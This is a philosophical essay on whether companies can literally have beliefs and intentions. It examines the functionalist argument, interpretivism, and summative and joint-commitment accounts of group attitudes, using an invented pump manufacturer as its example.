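# Whether organisations can believe and intend: the functionalist argument and the capacities it must ascribe

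## What it means to say that a company believes or intends

Philosophers who study group agency ask whether organisations such as companies, universities and states can have beliefs and intentions of their own. People talk as if they can, as when newspapers report what a government intends or what a central bank thinks about inflation. Social scientists do too. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List notes that economists often model a firm as a single actor with beliefs and preferences, and that international relations theorists have treated states this way in models of the Cold War.

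Philosophers disagree about whether companies literally believe or intend anything. One argument that they do starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. On this view, if some state of a company functions as a belief, the company has a belief. But anything that has one belief seems to need many others, along with concepts, perception, memory and the power to act, so the argument would have to ascribe all of these to the company too.

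The example throughout is an invented company that makes industrial pumps. It has a northern plant, a southern plant, a sales department, a finance committee and a board. In October the sales department reports that three large customers are cutting their budgets. The finance committee uses the report to forecast that orders will fall. The board adopts the forecast and resolves to close the northern plant by March. Managers then let the plant's supply contracts lapse, open talks with the union and start moving machine tools south. People would naturally say that the company intends to close its northern plant by March because it believes that orders will fall.

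### Belief, desire and intention

Philosophers call believing, wanting and intending propositional attitudes. Each is a state directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false, such as that orders will fall. Different subjects can take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, the sales director might fear that orders will fall, a rival firm might hope they will, and the company, if the ordinary description is right, might believe they will.

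The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts these states into a belief-like family, which includes suspecting and expecting, and a desire-like family, which includes wishing and hoping. The families differ in their direction of fit. A belief ought to fit the world, so if a company believes that orders will fall and they rise, its belief was mistaken. With a desire, the world ought to fit the desire. If the company wants lower costs and costs stay high, its desire is unsatisfied but not false. To believe a proposition is therefore to take it as true, and to desire it is to favour its coming true.

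Neither state has to occupy anyone's attention. A person can want for months to propose to a partner while thinking mostly about other things. Philosophers call such an attitude "standing", as opposed to "occurrent". Most of the attitudes people ascribe to companies would have to be standing, since nobody supposes that the pump manufacturer stops believing its forecast when its staff go home.

An intention has the same direction of fit as a desire, but to intend something is also to have settled on it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) argues that people are planning creatures and that intentions are typically parts of plans. Suppose the board had long found closing the northern plant and closing the southern plant equally attractive. Its beliefs and desires didn't determine which to close. Once the company intends to close a particular one, it no longer keeps weighing the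 two options.

A settled plan also limits what else one can sensibly plan. In Bratman's example, a man wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows he can't do both. He can rationally want both but not intend both, because intentions should meet a requirement Bratman calls strong consistency, meaning that it should be possible to carry out all of them together in a world where one's beliefs are true. So the pump manufacturer may regret losing an order that only the northern plant could fill in June, and in that sense still want it, but it can't rationally intend both to fill that order and to shut the plant in March.

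Intending also involves finding means. Plans usually start out with gaps, which have to be filled if the plan is to be carried out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) states that someone who intends an end, and believes that a certain step is necessary for it, should intend the step or give up the end. If the company intends to close the plant by March and believes that it must give ninety days' notice, it should intend to give notice by December or give up the March closure. A mere wish to be rid of the plant would not create that deadline.

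Bratman explains these demands by the purpose of intentions, which is to help people coordinate with others and with their later selves. This describes a company at least as well as it describes a person. For example, the transport office can't book lorries until somebody has settled which plant is closing.

Intending to do something is different from doing it intentionally. If a man keeps pumping water into a house after learning that the water is poisoned, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, even if he only wanted his wages and never intended them any harm. Likewise, the pump manufacturer may knowingly ruin a small supplier by closing the plant without intending the supplier's ruin. Philosophers also disagree about what the object of an intention is. We usually say "intend to" rather than "intend that", and some conclude that the object is an action rather than a proposition. The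 dispute makes little difference for companies, because whether the object is closing the plant or the proposition that the plant will close, we still need to ask how a company could be in such a state.

### Crowds, organisations and three kinds of collective attitude

Some groups have no beliefs or intentions of their own. List's example is the people who happen to be in Times Square at a given moment. Even a stampede is best explained by many individuals reacting to one another, and List sees no more reason to ascribe agency to it than to an avalanche. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018), Margaret Gilbert hesitates to count crowds as social, because many lack the norms and commitments that she thinks make a group social.

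An organisation has roles, rules and a decision procedure that survives changes of membership. Peter French built an account of corporate agency on such decision structures. If a pump manufacturer has decided to close a plant in March, all its directors could retire in January and the company would still be on course to close it.

Structure alone doesn't tell us whose belief we are reporting, however. List distinguishes three kinds of collective attitude, and everyday speech slides between them.

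- An **aggregate** attitude is a summary of what individuals think, produced by some rule such as majority or average. The community of climate scientists believes in human-induced climate change in this sense. The individuals need not know of one another, and a different rule may give a different answer.
- A **common** attitude is one that every member holds, that every member believes every other member holds, that every member believes every other member believes the others hold, and so on upwards. A currency keeps its value because of common beliefs about it.
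- A **corporate** attitude belongs to the organisation itself, as an agent. A state may act, through its intelligence services, on beliefs that have never crossed the minds of most of its citizens.

All three kinds of belief could exist at the pump manufacturer. If a survey finds that 260 of its 400 employees expect orders to fall, there is an aggregate belief by majority rule. If the finance director presents the figures to all the staff together, and everyone is convinced and can see that everyone else is, there is a common belief. The corporate belief, if there is one, is whatever leads the company to buy less steel, freeze hiring and close a plant. It could persist even if most employees expected orders to rise.

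Only the corporate kind requires that the group be an agent. List defines an agent as a system with beliefs about its environment, desires or goals for it, and a capacity to act on the goals in line with the beliefs. He deliberately keeps this definition minimal, leaving out consciousness and moral standing, but he does require some rationality, and he puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a group is an agent. We presume that human beings are agents unless they show severe and persistent irrationality, but we make no such presumption about groups. If the pump manufacturer announced the closure while hiring fifty people at the northern plant and ordering new furnaces for it, one might put this down to a local muddle of the sort that people also get into. If everything it did were like that, it would be sensible to conclude that the company was not an agent, only a lot of people working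 at cross purposes.

These definitions appear circular, because corporate attitudes are the attitudes of a group agent, and a group agent is a group that has corporate attitudes. List avoids the circularity by defining belief and desire independently, by what they do, which is the functionalist approach.

### Functionalism and interpretivism

The standard illustration is pain, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) calls it simplistic. In this example, pain is defined as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. This definition describes a functional role, which consists of what typically causes a state, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres might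 play the role. In a silicon Martian or an android, something else might play it, and the Martian or android would then be in pain too. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. The rival view that each type of mental state is a type of brain state seems to rule out such cases, because a creature with a different sort of brain could not share our pains or beliefs, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation.

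Functionalism also differs from the older behaviourist view that a belief is just a disposition to behave in a certain way. A man who believes that it will rain may, for example, leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. What a belief leads to depends on what else the believer wants and believes, so the definition of one mental state has to mention others. This could make the definitions circular in a new way, which David Lewis avoids by defining the whole family of states at once. To define pain, one writes down all the generalisations about pain and related states, replaces every mental term with a variable, and claims that there are states *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* such that injury tends to cause *x*, and *x* tends to produce *y*, *z*, *w* and wincing. The resulting claim contains no mental terms and doesn't mention nerves or silicon, so anything that fits the pattern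 has the states, whatever it is made of.

List applies this to organisations by defining a belief as a state whose role is to represent how things are in the environment, and a desire as a state whose role is to set a target for how they should be. In the pump manufacturer, the candidate for the belief would be the adopted forecast together with the habits by which buyers and managers consult it and act on it. Functionalism doesn't by itself show that this arrangement of people, records and procedures plays the role of a belief, but it does remove the quick objection that it couldn't because companies don't have brains.

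Interpretivists ascribe beliefs on the basis of outward behaviour. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of those beliefs. We do this with people all the time, and it also works on a chess computer, which won't take your knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, a steel merchant has the right kind of evidence that a pump manufacturer is a believer if he correctly predicts its purchases, its redundancies and its line in the union talks by asking what it believes and wants, even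 if he has never seen its boardroom.

Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, states the view more exactly: someone believes a proposition if and only if an ideal interpreter with the appropriate information would be disposed to ascribe that belief to them. On this view, whether a system has a belief can still be an objective matter. Dennett holds that it is, although one can discern the belief only by taking up the intentional stance.

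The two views differ over how much a thing's internal workings matter. Byrne discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a human body without a brain, run by a Martian computer that stores an enormous list of what a typical person would do in every circumstance. The body behaves exactly as a person would. Peacocke denies that it has any beliefs. Byrne finds that debatable, and adds that an interpretivist could let the interpreter know about such inner facts where they matter. Dennett, though, thinks the interpreter doesn't need to look inside the head. A second pump manufacturer might have staff who look up every action in a vast manual of instructions, with nobody forecasting anything. From the outside it would be indistinguishable from the first. An interpretivist of Dennett's kind would have grounds to say that both companies have beliefs, while a functionalist would ask whether anything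 in the second plays the role that the forecast plays in the first. In real companies the two tests will mostly give the same result, because nobody has such a manual and a company's predictable behaviour normally comes from its forecasts, budgets and plans.

### Meaning, truth and usefulness

People who disagree about whether companies believe things often confuse three questions: what ordinary statements about a company's beliefs mean, whether those statements are literally true, and whether they are useful.

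Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, held that ascribing a mental state to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. On this view, the working class is determined to resist a law when all or most workers are. This is the origin of what philosophers now call summative accounts. If Quinton is right, statements about what groups believe can easily be true, but their truth does not support the idea of a group agent. A person could also reject his account of what these statements mean and still think that they are all false.

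Ascribing beliefs or desires to something can be useful even if it has none. Dennett recalls an electrician who explained how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but that it sometimes gets tricked. The advice may be excellent, but few people would infer from it that lightning has desires. Someone might say the same of companies, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes the view that talk of what the Federal Reserve believes is a convenient fiction and strictly false. It also gives the usual replies. Courts hold tobacco companies literally responsible for what they did, which seems to presuppose that the companies really intended it. Ascribing attitudes to groups helps to predict and explain what they do, which would be surprising if the ascriptions were simply false. The view also implies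 that journalists, lawyers and social scientists spread falsehoods daily.

These replies shift the burden of argument but settle little. A legal practice can rest on a fiction, false theories sometimes predict well (as the encyclopedia concedes), and many people can make the same mistake at once. The reply from prediction is strongest for an interpretivist, who holds that having beliefs consists in predictive success that is reliable and covers many sorts of behaviour. A functionalist can accept the same success as evidence but must also ask what inside the company produces it.

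The main question is whether it is literally true that the pump manufacturer, as distinct from its directors and staff, believes that orders will fall and intends to close the plant. To know which claim we are assessing, we need to know what "believes" and "intends" mean when applied to a company. The usefulness of describing the company this way is relevant as evidence about whether the description is true.

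## The functionalist argument, premise by premise

The functionalist argument that the pump manufacturer literally believes and intends things has three premises.

1. To have an attitude is to be in a state with a certain functional role.
2. The role leaves open what the state is made of.
3. Some organisations have states with roles of this kind.

If all three are true, some organisations have attitudes.

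Baysan (2022) gives a compact version of the argument in *Are Propositional Attitudes Mental States?*. The role of the belief that it will rain this afternoon plausibly includes arising from information about the likelihood of rain and leading to reports that it will rain. A human forecaster can be in a state with this role because of her neurons, and a weather forecasting agency can be in one because of how it is organised. If the role is all there is to the belief, the agency believes that it will rain in the same sense as the forecaster does.

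Baysan also explains how the argument improves on an appeal to usefulness. He agrees that although ascribing beliefs to a group may help us predict it, this alone doesn't show that the group has them. The case is stronger if we also have a theory of belief that covers groups without special pleading. He thinks functionalism is such a theory, because functionalists already held that different materials could play the same role. But he assumes functionalism rather than defending it, and in a blog post about the paper he says he is not entirely convinced that groups can really have beliefs and desires (Baysan 2022).

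Functionalism also answers a question that some other accounts of group belief leave open. On one such account, for a group to believe something is for each of its members to accept it. Tollefsen (2025), in *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, objects that this may explain how a group's view comes about, but does not explain why that arrangement of individual attitudes should count as a belief. A functionalist can say that the arrangement counts as a belief if it does what beliefs do. This answer won't persuade people who reject functionalism. Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, observes that philosophers typically divide over group attitudes according to whether they accept functionalism about the mind.

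### The closure plan in the role of an intention

Whether a company has a state with the role of an intention is partly a factual question. On Bratman's account, intentions settle what to do, rule out incompatible plans and prompt a search for ways to carry them out. They also normally come from what the agent believes and wants, and they usually lead to action.

The pump manufacturer's plan begins when its sales department reports that three large customers are cutting their budgets. The finance committee uses the report to make a forecast. The forecast starts to work like a belief once other parts of the company rely on it, for example when buyers order less steel. The company also has a target, say keeping its costs below its revenue, which works like a desire as long as managers check results against it and act when results fall short. Based on the forecast and the target, the board resolves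 to close the northern plant by March.

After the resolution, people in the company behave differently. Analysts stop comparing the two plants. The sales director turns down a June order that only the northern plant could fill. The legal department counts back ninety days from March and tells the managers that they must give notice by December. Instructions then go out to let the supply contracts lapse, open talks with the union and move the machine tools south.

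A functional role is a causal one, so this sequence of events isn't quite enough. The board must also have been disposed to decide otherwise if the forecast had been for rising orders, and the machine tools must have been going to stay where they were unless the board decided to close the plant. The plan should also be open to revision. If orders recovered strongly in January and nobody in the company could reopen the question, the closure would look more like a mechanical chain of events than like someone carrying out an intention.

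The state that plays the role of an intention is the whole arrangement by which the plan guides what people do, not the minute in which the secretary records the vote. The vote is the usual way of bringing that arrangement about. If managers at this company always ignored the board, the minute would have none of the right effects and the company would not intend to close anything. Managers might also spend a year deliberately running the plant down, in a coordinated way, before the board voted to close it. A functionalist could then say that the company intended to close the plant before it officially decided to.

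### Different versions of the argument

Peter French's version, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), rests on what he called a corporate internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which shows who holds which position and who answers to whom, and a set of rules, including the company's established policies, for recognising when a decision is the company's. If five directors vote to close a plant at a properly called meeting, and the rules reserve the matter to the board, we can redescribe their vote as the company's deciding to close it. We could not do so if the same five raised their hands in a restaurant. French held that when an act carries out corporate policy in this way, we can properly say that the company did it for its own reasons, out of a corporate desire and a corporate belief.

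French's account explains well which human acts count as the company's, but explains less well why the result is an intention. A tennis club's rules also settle who has won the trophy, but winning is not a mental state. For an official decision to count as an intention, it must also go on to control what the company does.

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit start from this control. In *Group Agency* (2011), they call something an agent if it has states that represent its environment, states that motivate it, and a capacity to act on its environment by combining the two. These conditions don't require an organisation chart, and a company could meet them through informal habits. But List and Pettit also put considerable weight on rationality. According to Rupert's *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019), they argue that a group needs carefully designed procedures if its judgements are to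 be consistent, coherent and complete. A group's judgements are complete if it endorses either each relevant proposition or its negation. One reason such procedures are needed is that majority voting on connected questions can leave a group with contradictory views.

List gives a further argument, which Rupert quotes, that some real organisations are agents. The best social-scientific theories of some phenomena, such as how firms behave in markets, ascribe beliefs and desires of the functionalist kind to groups. These theories are committed to group agents, in the sense that they can be true only if such agents exist. We should accept the commitments of our best scientific theories unless we find a reason not to, so we should accept, for now, that there are group agents.

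Björnsson and Hess (2017) proceed more cautiously in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*. They describe beliefs, desires and free action by what they do, argue that these functional states are the ones that rational agency requires, and then try to show that a company can have them. Their example is Acme, an invented maker of industrial chemicals. Acme is committed to the claim that new products are a good way to increase profit, and its goals are to make a profit and be environmentally responsible. It adopts a plan for a new product line that fits this commitment and both goals. Björnsson and Hess would not be surprised to see Acme weaken its environmental commitment if the environmentally responsible version turned out to be wildly expensive, or publicise that version if it proved popular.

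In the example, Acme adjusts each of its commitments in the light of the others, a feature that List and Pettit's conditions leave rather vague. Some of these commitments concern Acme itself, such as what it is able to do. Björnsson and Hess call this a "rational point of view", Carol Rovane's term for the point of view from which an agent deliberates. Board members reason from it when they vote. A director who personally cares nothing for rivers might still vote for the cleaner process because Acme's commitments favour it.

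Björnsson and Hess call Acme's commitments "rationally equivalent" to beliefs, desires and intentions. They say that a full-blown belief may have aspects that rational agency doesn't need, and they claim only that companies can have the aspects it does need. They think the commitments literally are beliefs, desires and intentions on several standard theories, but they set that claim aside and their paper doesn't depend on it.

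### Tollefsen's interpretivist argument

Deborah Tollefsen reached a similar conclusion by another route. Her *Organizations as true believers* (2002) argues that corporations really do have intentional states, meaning states that are about something, such as beliefs and intentions. In *Interpreting Organizations*, she gives the argument in its simplest form. Something is an intentional agent if and only if we can interpret it. Organisations have a rational point of view, so we can interpret them. Therefore, organisations are genuine intentional agents.

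In *Groups as Agents*, Tollefsen holds that when we interpret something as an agent, we assume that it is rational and can assess whether its attitudes are true and consistent. We then ascribe to it the attitudes that a rational agent ought to have. These ascriptions are justified if they explain a lot and predict successfully, not merely if they are convenient. Tollefsen holds that our practice of interpreting groups extends our practice with people and follows the same rules. So if some groups merit the assumption of rationality, we have good grounds for counting them as agents. To test that assumption at the pump manufacturer, we would check whether the finance committee compares its forecasts with actual orders, and whether anyone objects when two departments plan on incompatible figures.

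With this route, Tollefsen doesn't have to specify the causal role of each attitude, find the state inside the company that plays it, or show that company beliefs and human beliefs have similar mechanisms. But her argument depends entirely on the claim that whatever we can interpret in this way is an agent. Critics will reject that claim if they think a company without forecasts, run entirely from a giant manual, would have no beliefs.

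In her 2025 paper Tollefsen doubts an assumption she finds on all sides of the debate, that in ascribing attitudes we are only trying to detect states that already exist. Drawing on the philosopher Victoria McGeer, she argues that ascriptions also regulate behaviour. If she tells a friend she intends to go to the gym, he will expect to see her there, and she will have to explain herself if she doesn't turn up. Once newspapers have reported that the pump manufacturer intends to close its plant in March, its suppliers and its union will hold it to this, and its managers will have a reason to make their departments act accordingly. So we may succeed in predicting companies partly because our ascriptions make them more predictable. This needn't count against premise 3, since a company that outsiders have pressed into consistency really does have a plan that guides what it does. But the habit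 of ascribing attitudes could have come before the states that make the ascriptions true.

### Ludwig's objections

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig objects that nobody has an adequate functionalist theory of belief or intention for a company to satisfy. Philosophers tend to describe the role of a belief in a sentence or two, as Baysan does for rain, without specifying the rest. Ludwig also charges that the argument affirms the consequent, which means inferring the "if" part of a conditional from the "then" part. If the pump manufacturer believed that orders would fall, it would buy less steel. It does buy less steel, but it doesn't follow that it believes anything.

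A functionalist can answer the complaint about logic. According to premise 1, believing is having a state with the whole role, so if the company has such a state, it believes. But this makes premise 3 harder to support, because buying less steel is only a small part of the role. The defender has evidence that something in the company does part of what a belief does, and she infers that it does the rest. We often make such inferences about other people, but they are built like us, and we have no uncontroversial case of a company with beliefs to start from.

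The missing theory is the more serious problem. People can often tell that something fits a description before the description is complete, as doctors could tell that a patient had an infection long before they had a full account of infection. But the parts of the role that nobody has written down may be exactly the parts a company can't fill, such as connections with perception or feeling. The best reply is probably to claim less, as Björnsson and Hess do. They name the functions that rational agency requires and argue that companies have them, so an opponent has to say which further function matters and why. This is reasonable, but it gives up the plain conclusion that the company believes orders will fall, at least until someone shows that belief requires nothing further.

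Ludwig also has a rival explanation of how we talk about companies. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), he analyses the positions in a company as status roles. Something has a status function when it has that function because people collectively accept that it does, as when a banknote can settle a debt. A status role also depends on collective acceptance, but its occupant has to carry out the function partly through her own intentional actions. For example, the chair of the board can sign a closure order because everyone accepts that the chair may do so, and she signs it intentionally. If the closure can be fully explained this way, a defender of corporate attitudes can't simply claim that those attitudes best explain what the company does.

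### Common sense, science and natural kinds

Functionalists disagree about how to identify the role of a belief. Common-sense functionalists take it from platitudes, such as that someone who believes it will rain, and wants to stay dry, will tend to carry an umbrella. Scientific functionalists take it from whatever psychology discovers. The choice strongly affects the case for saying that companies have beliefs. Baysan uses the common-sense version, and he concedes that an overly empirical approach would be unlikely to find any role that a belief could play in both a person and a weather agency.

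Rupert thinks science should decide whether a company's beliefs and a person's beliefs belong to the same natural kind, meaning a category that marks a real division in nature and that scientists can use to explain things. Using the same word for both doesn't show that they do, since people call two different minerals "jade". People and groups also lead very different lives. As Rupert points out, groups don't post dating profiles or put their babies down for naps. He wouldn't be surprised if the states behind a human life turned out to differ in kind from the states behind a court's decisions, even if social scientists had good reason to study both.

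Rupert's main argument uses functionalism against List. On a functionalist view, a mental state's identity depends on its place in a network that also includes hope, fear, memory, perception and much else. If psychologists wrote out the human network in even modest detail, and social scientists did the same for a company, Rupert thinks it highly doubtful that the two would have the same structure. They might match in places, for instance where a household and a firm both try to get the most out of a budget. But if the whole network determines what each state is, a match in a few situations doesn't show that the states are the same.

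Rupert thinks that leaving the detail out only replaces one problem with another. List needs a role detailed enough to explain behaviour, but not so detailed that companies clearly lack it. Cognitive scientists mostly work on the details. Some propose, for example, that when the brain sends a command to the arm, it also sends a copy to a circuit that quickly simulates the movement, so that the brain can correct the arm before it misses. Nobody expects a finance committee to have anything like this. If we remove all such details and keep only "a state that represents" and "a state that motivates", the description may be too general to explain anything.

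Rupert proposes a test for settling such questions, called "tweak-and-extend". Physicists begin with a simple equation for an idealised pendulum, add a term for friction, then a term for an outside force, and find that the resulting family of equations fits many different systems. This is strong evidence that those systems are all harmonic oscillators. Likewise, if we could adjust our best model of human cognition step by step until it fitted a company, and the part shared by both versions still helped explain how people and companies behave, we would have evidence that the two belong to the same kind.

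Rupert suggests that a cognitive system is a lasting set of mechanisms that contribute to many sorts of intelligent behaviour in overlapping combinations. To identify the system, we estimate, for each combination, how likely some of its mechanisms are to contribute given that the rest do. We then pick out the mechanisms that keep appearing in the combinations with high probabilities. Four mechanisms and one sort of behaviour give fifty such probabilities. A company might pass a modified version of this test. At the pump manufacturer, for example, the sales department, the finance committee and the transport office combine in various ways to set prices, settle strikes and close plants.

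But Rupert ends up pessimistic, partly because one could probably find such a measure for any lasting system, including a chemical one. He also thinks that typical groups aren't flexible enough. The US Supreme Court produces decisions and a basketball team plays basketball, but neither does much else as a group. A person is more versatile than any specialised part of her brain, whereas a group is almost always less versatile than the people who act for it. The pump manufacturer is more versatile than a basketball team, since it borrows, designs, hires, sues and negotiates, but it is still less versatile than its receptionist, who can raise a child as well as do her job.

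Rupert's argument is strong against List, who himself appeals to science, but weaker against someone who only wants ordinary statements about companies to be literally true. A human heart and a pump manufacturer's machines are all literally pumps. No one could turn a physiologist's model of heart muscle into an engineer's model of an impeller with a few small adjustments, but that doesn't make "the heart is a pump" a metaphor. "Belief" could likewise apply to whatever does a certain job. But a common-sense functionalist who takes this line can't assume that what psychologists discover about human beliefs, such as how people form them or why they cling to them, will also hold for companies.

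### Desire and the fire brigade

In *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states*, Leffler (2023) objects to premise 3 on different grounds. He argues that if companies had attitudes, some of them would need a kind of desire that doesn't exist.

The usual view is that beliefs represent the world and desires motivate us to change it, and that no basic mental state does both. Alex Gregory is among the philosophers who disagree. He holds that to desire something is to believe that you have a reason to bring it about, so a desire is also a representation. Leffler objects that this view would create an enormous amount of disagreement. In an example he takes from Avery Archer, someone wants to smoke while believing that he has no reason to. If his desire were itself a belief about reasons, he would be contradicting himself. Similarly, whenever one person wanted another drink and her friend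 believed that she shouldn't have one, they would be disagreeing about the facts.

Leffler thinks it more plausible that desires don't describe anything, and he supports this with everyday experience. Thirst on a hot day is vivid in a way that beliefs rarely are. Desires linger when the evidence is against them, and they lead to wishful thinking, as when someone who drinks too much wine looks for proof that wine is healthy. We can also want things without seeing anything good in them. Leffler says he might want to watch a film because it is bad.

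Leffler then considers a fire brigade, which looks like a good example of a group agent. Its central aim is to put out fires, it receives information, and it has a structure for acting on that information. When the alarm sounds, it responds. Leffler argues that if the brigade has attitudes at all, the best explanation of its response is a single state that both registers the fire and motivates the brigade to act. Since he has argued that there are no such states, he concludes that the brigade has no attitudes of its own. He treats the case as a test for organisations in general, because a realist about group agents should be able to explain actions like the brigade's response to an alarm.

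Leffler rejects the obvious reply that the brigade has two separate states, a standing desire to put out fires and a belief, which it gets from the alarm, that there is a fire at the school. He argues that separate states might fail to connect, so that in a vast range of possible situations the brigade would hear the alarm and not be moved to act. He thinks this is incompatible with how central putting out fires is to a fire brigade. For the same reason, he rejects the suggestions that the alarm produces a belief which then causes a desire, and that the brigade has an intention made up of a belief and a desire.

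This seems to be the weakest step in his argument. Real fire brigades sometimes hear an alarm and stay where they are, for example when they are on strike, and they are still fire brigades. A devoted father who hears his daughter scream will run to her at once, and protecting her may be as central to his life as anything could be. We still explain what he does by a belief that she is in danger and a desire that she be safe. An organisation with no interest in putting out fires may not count as a fire brigade, but that is a fact about what we call a fire brigade, and it doesn't show that the brigade's information and its aim are one state. The pump manufacturer's information and aim can easily change separately, since a better forecast would change what the company believes about orders without changing its target for costs.

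### Systems made of minded parts

Premise 2 leaves open what the state is made of, so it permits states made of people. Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, proposed in a 1967 paper now known as *The Nature of Mental States* that to be capable of feeling pain is to have a certain kind of functional organisation. But he excluded anything that can be divided into parts which each have that kind of organisation, because he wanted to rule out swarms of bees as single feelers of pain. The same exclusion in an account of belief would mean that the pump manufacturer could not believe anything, because its directors can have beliefs.

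Nothing else in functionalism seems to justify the clause. If a state's causes and effects make it a belief, it shouldn't matter whether the believer's parts have beliefs too. Ned Block also argued that the clause gives the wrong result in some cases. He imagined tiny intelligent creatures who build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them so that the ships behave just as those particles do. Suppose you moved to their region of space and, as you ate and breathed, these ships gradually replaced the particles in your body. You would go on talking and working as before, so it is hard to believe that your mental life would end because intelligent creatures were flying the ships, as Putnam's clause implies.

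One could narrow the clause so that a system lacks an attitude of its own when its state plays its role only because its parts have attitudes about the same matter. This would exclude the pump manufacturer, whose directors know that they are closing a plant, but not you, because the pilots in Block's story know nothing about you or your plans. It seems less arbitrary than Putnam's version, since in the company's case there is a real worry about counting the same belief twice. But it is no longer an objection to premise 2, because it concerns whether the company's attitude is anything over and above its members' attitudes, and this does not depend on what the members are made of.

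### Thermostats and chess computers

If the conditions for having attitudes are loose enough to include companies, they may include many other things too. A thermostat seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions because it has a metal strip that bends with the temperature, a dial that sets a target, and a switch that turns on the boiler when the room is too cold. Some people would say this refutes the argument.

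List and Pettit allow very simple systems to count as agents. They introduce their conditions with a small robot that moves around a table and sets upright any cylinder it finds on its side. Dennett, in *True Believers*, is willing to start with a thermostat. He imagines giving it more and more ways to find out about the room and act on it, such as seeing whether anyone is at home or ordering more fuel. The more connections it has, the more definite it becomes what its states are about, and he thinks there is no single moment at which it starts really to represent the world. On this view, the thermostat is at the bottom of a scale on which a company is much higher.

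A chess computer is somewhere in between. It represents the position on the board, aims at checkmate, and picks its moves accordingly. In a passage that Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett remarks that some computers are undeniably intentional systems in his sense, whether or not any computer can have thoughts or desires, because adopting the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them. Anyone who infers real belief from successful prediction needs to explain what justifies the inference, which is no easier for companies than for chess computers.

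Someone who wants to exclude the machines and keep the company could ask for more than the three conditions. One possible requirement is Tollefsen's rational point of view, since a finance committee, unlike a thermostat, can ask whether one of its beliefs fits with the others. Another is flexibility, which Rupert complains that specialised programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue lack. The pump manufacturer has at least some. Both proposals add to the role that a belief must play. The company would have to be able to check its belief that orders will fall against its other beliefs, and to use it for purposes that nobody had in mind when the finance committee drew up the forecast.

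## Whether the attitude is the organisation's or its members'

A state of the pump manufacturer could do everything that a belief does and still be nothing more than its directors' beliefs. It would then be true that the company believes orders will fall, but the company would not be a believer in addition to the people in it. Philosophers who want to avoid positing an additional believer have usually tried to explain the group's attitude in terms of its members' attitudes.

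### Adding up the members

On Anthony Quinton's simple summative account, a group believes whatever all or most of its members believe. This suits the working class, which has no board or formal records, but it suits a company poorly. If all 400 employees of the pump manufacturer believe that the local football club will be relegated, the company still has no view about football, and nothing it buys, sells or plans depends on one.

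In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every member of a philosophy department believes that eating meat is immoral, but they all keep quiet about it because they fear how colleagues and students would react. We would hardly say that the department believes eating meat is immoral, apparently because the members keep their belief secret. A more complex summative account therefore requires that most members believe the proposition and also that it is common knowledge in the group that they do, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

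This doesn't help with the football club, since the employees may talk about little else. Margaret Gilbert gives a neater counterexample. A company sets up one committee to write a dress code and another to assess its new phone system, and by coincidence appoints the same people to both. Every member thinks spandex trousers are wrong for the office and knows that the others think so too. The Dress Code committee may well believe that spandex is inappropriate, but the Phone committee needn't. Yet the two committees have the same members, with the same beliefs and the same common knowledge, so on the complex account either both committees believe it or neither does.

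A few philosophers, such as Angelo Corlett, still defend the simple account. One could argue that the Phone committee has a belief about spandex but never has occasion to mention it. We treat some shared background knowledge this way. If the committee had to send someone to Paris to look at a switchboard, its members' knowledge that Paris is in France would guide what it did. Spandex is different, because if an employee asked the Phone committee for a ruling on her trousers, it should tell her to ask a different committee.

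Gilbert also denies that most members have to share the group's belief. In the encyclopedia's example, a group of politicians votes to ban a type of abortion because constituents have pressed for it, although none of the politicians personally thinks there should be a ban. People would still say, based on the vote, that the group believes there should be a ban.

It is no easier to build a group's intention out of its members' intentions. John Searle compares people in a park who run for shelter when it starts to rain with actors who make the same movements as part of a play. Each person in the park intends to run to the shelter, whereas the actors intend to do it together. Searle argues that no collection of "I intend" statements, even with beliefs about one another added, amounts to "we intend". But he puts the we-intention inside each actor's head, and holds that somebody could have one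 while hallucinating all the other people. His account therefore describes a special kind of individual intention, and doesn't explain how several such intentions coordinate anything.

Bratman's account of shared intention requires coordination. On this account, two people share an intention to paint a house when each intends that *they* paint it, each intends that they do so because of both their intentions and through compatible plans, and all this is common knowledge between them. If each only intended to paint the house, and both knew it, they might still paint it on different days and avoid each other. Their detailed plans can differ, but if one will only use green paint and the other will only use white, they don't yet share an intention.

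Bratman thinks a shared intention consists of the participants' attitudes and the relations between them, and doesn't belong to a plural agent. This would describe the pump manufacturer's directors well if they had planned the closure together as equals, but it doesn't describe the driver taking the machine tools south, who may intend only to deliver a load and get home by six.

### Joint commitment

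On Gilbert's account, a group believes a proposition when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. The commitment takes effect once every member has openly shown that they are ready to enter it and this is common knowledge. It then binds them all, and nobody can cancel it alone. When they act as members, they owe it to one another to speak and act as though the proposition were true, but they need not believe it themselves.

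This deals with the case of the two committees, because the same people can make a commitment as the Dress Code committee that they haven't made as the Phone committee. It also explains a familiar reproach. If a director of the pump manufacturer tells a customer at a trade fair that "we expect orders to hold up", her colleagues can complain that the company doesn't think so, even if she does.

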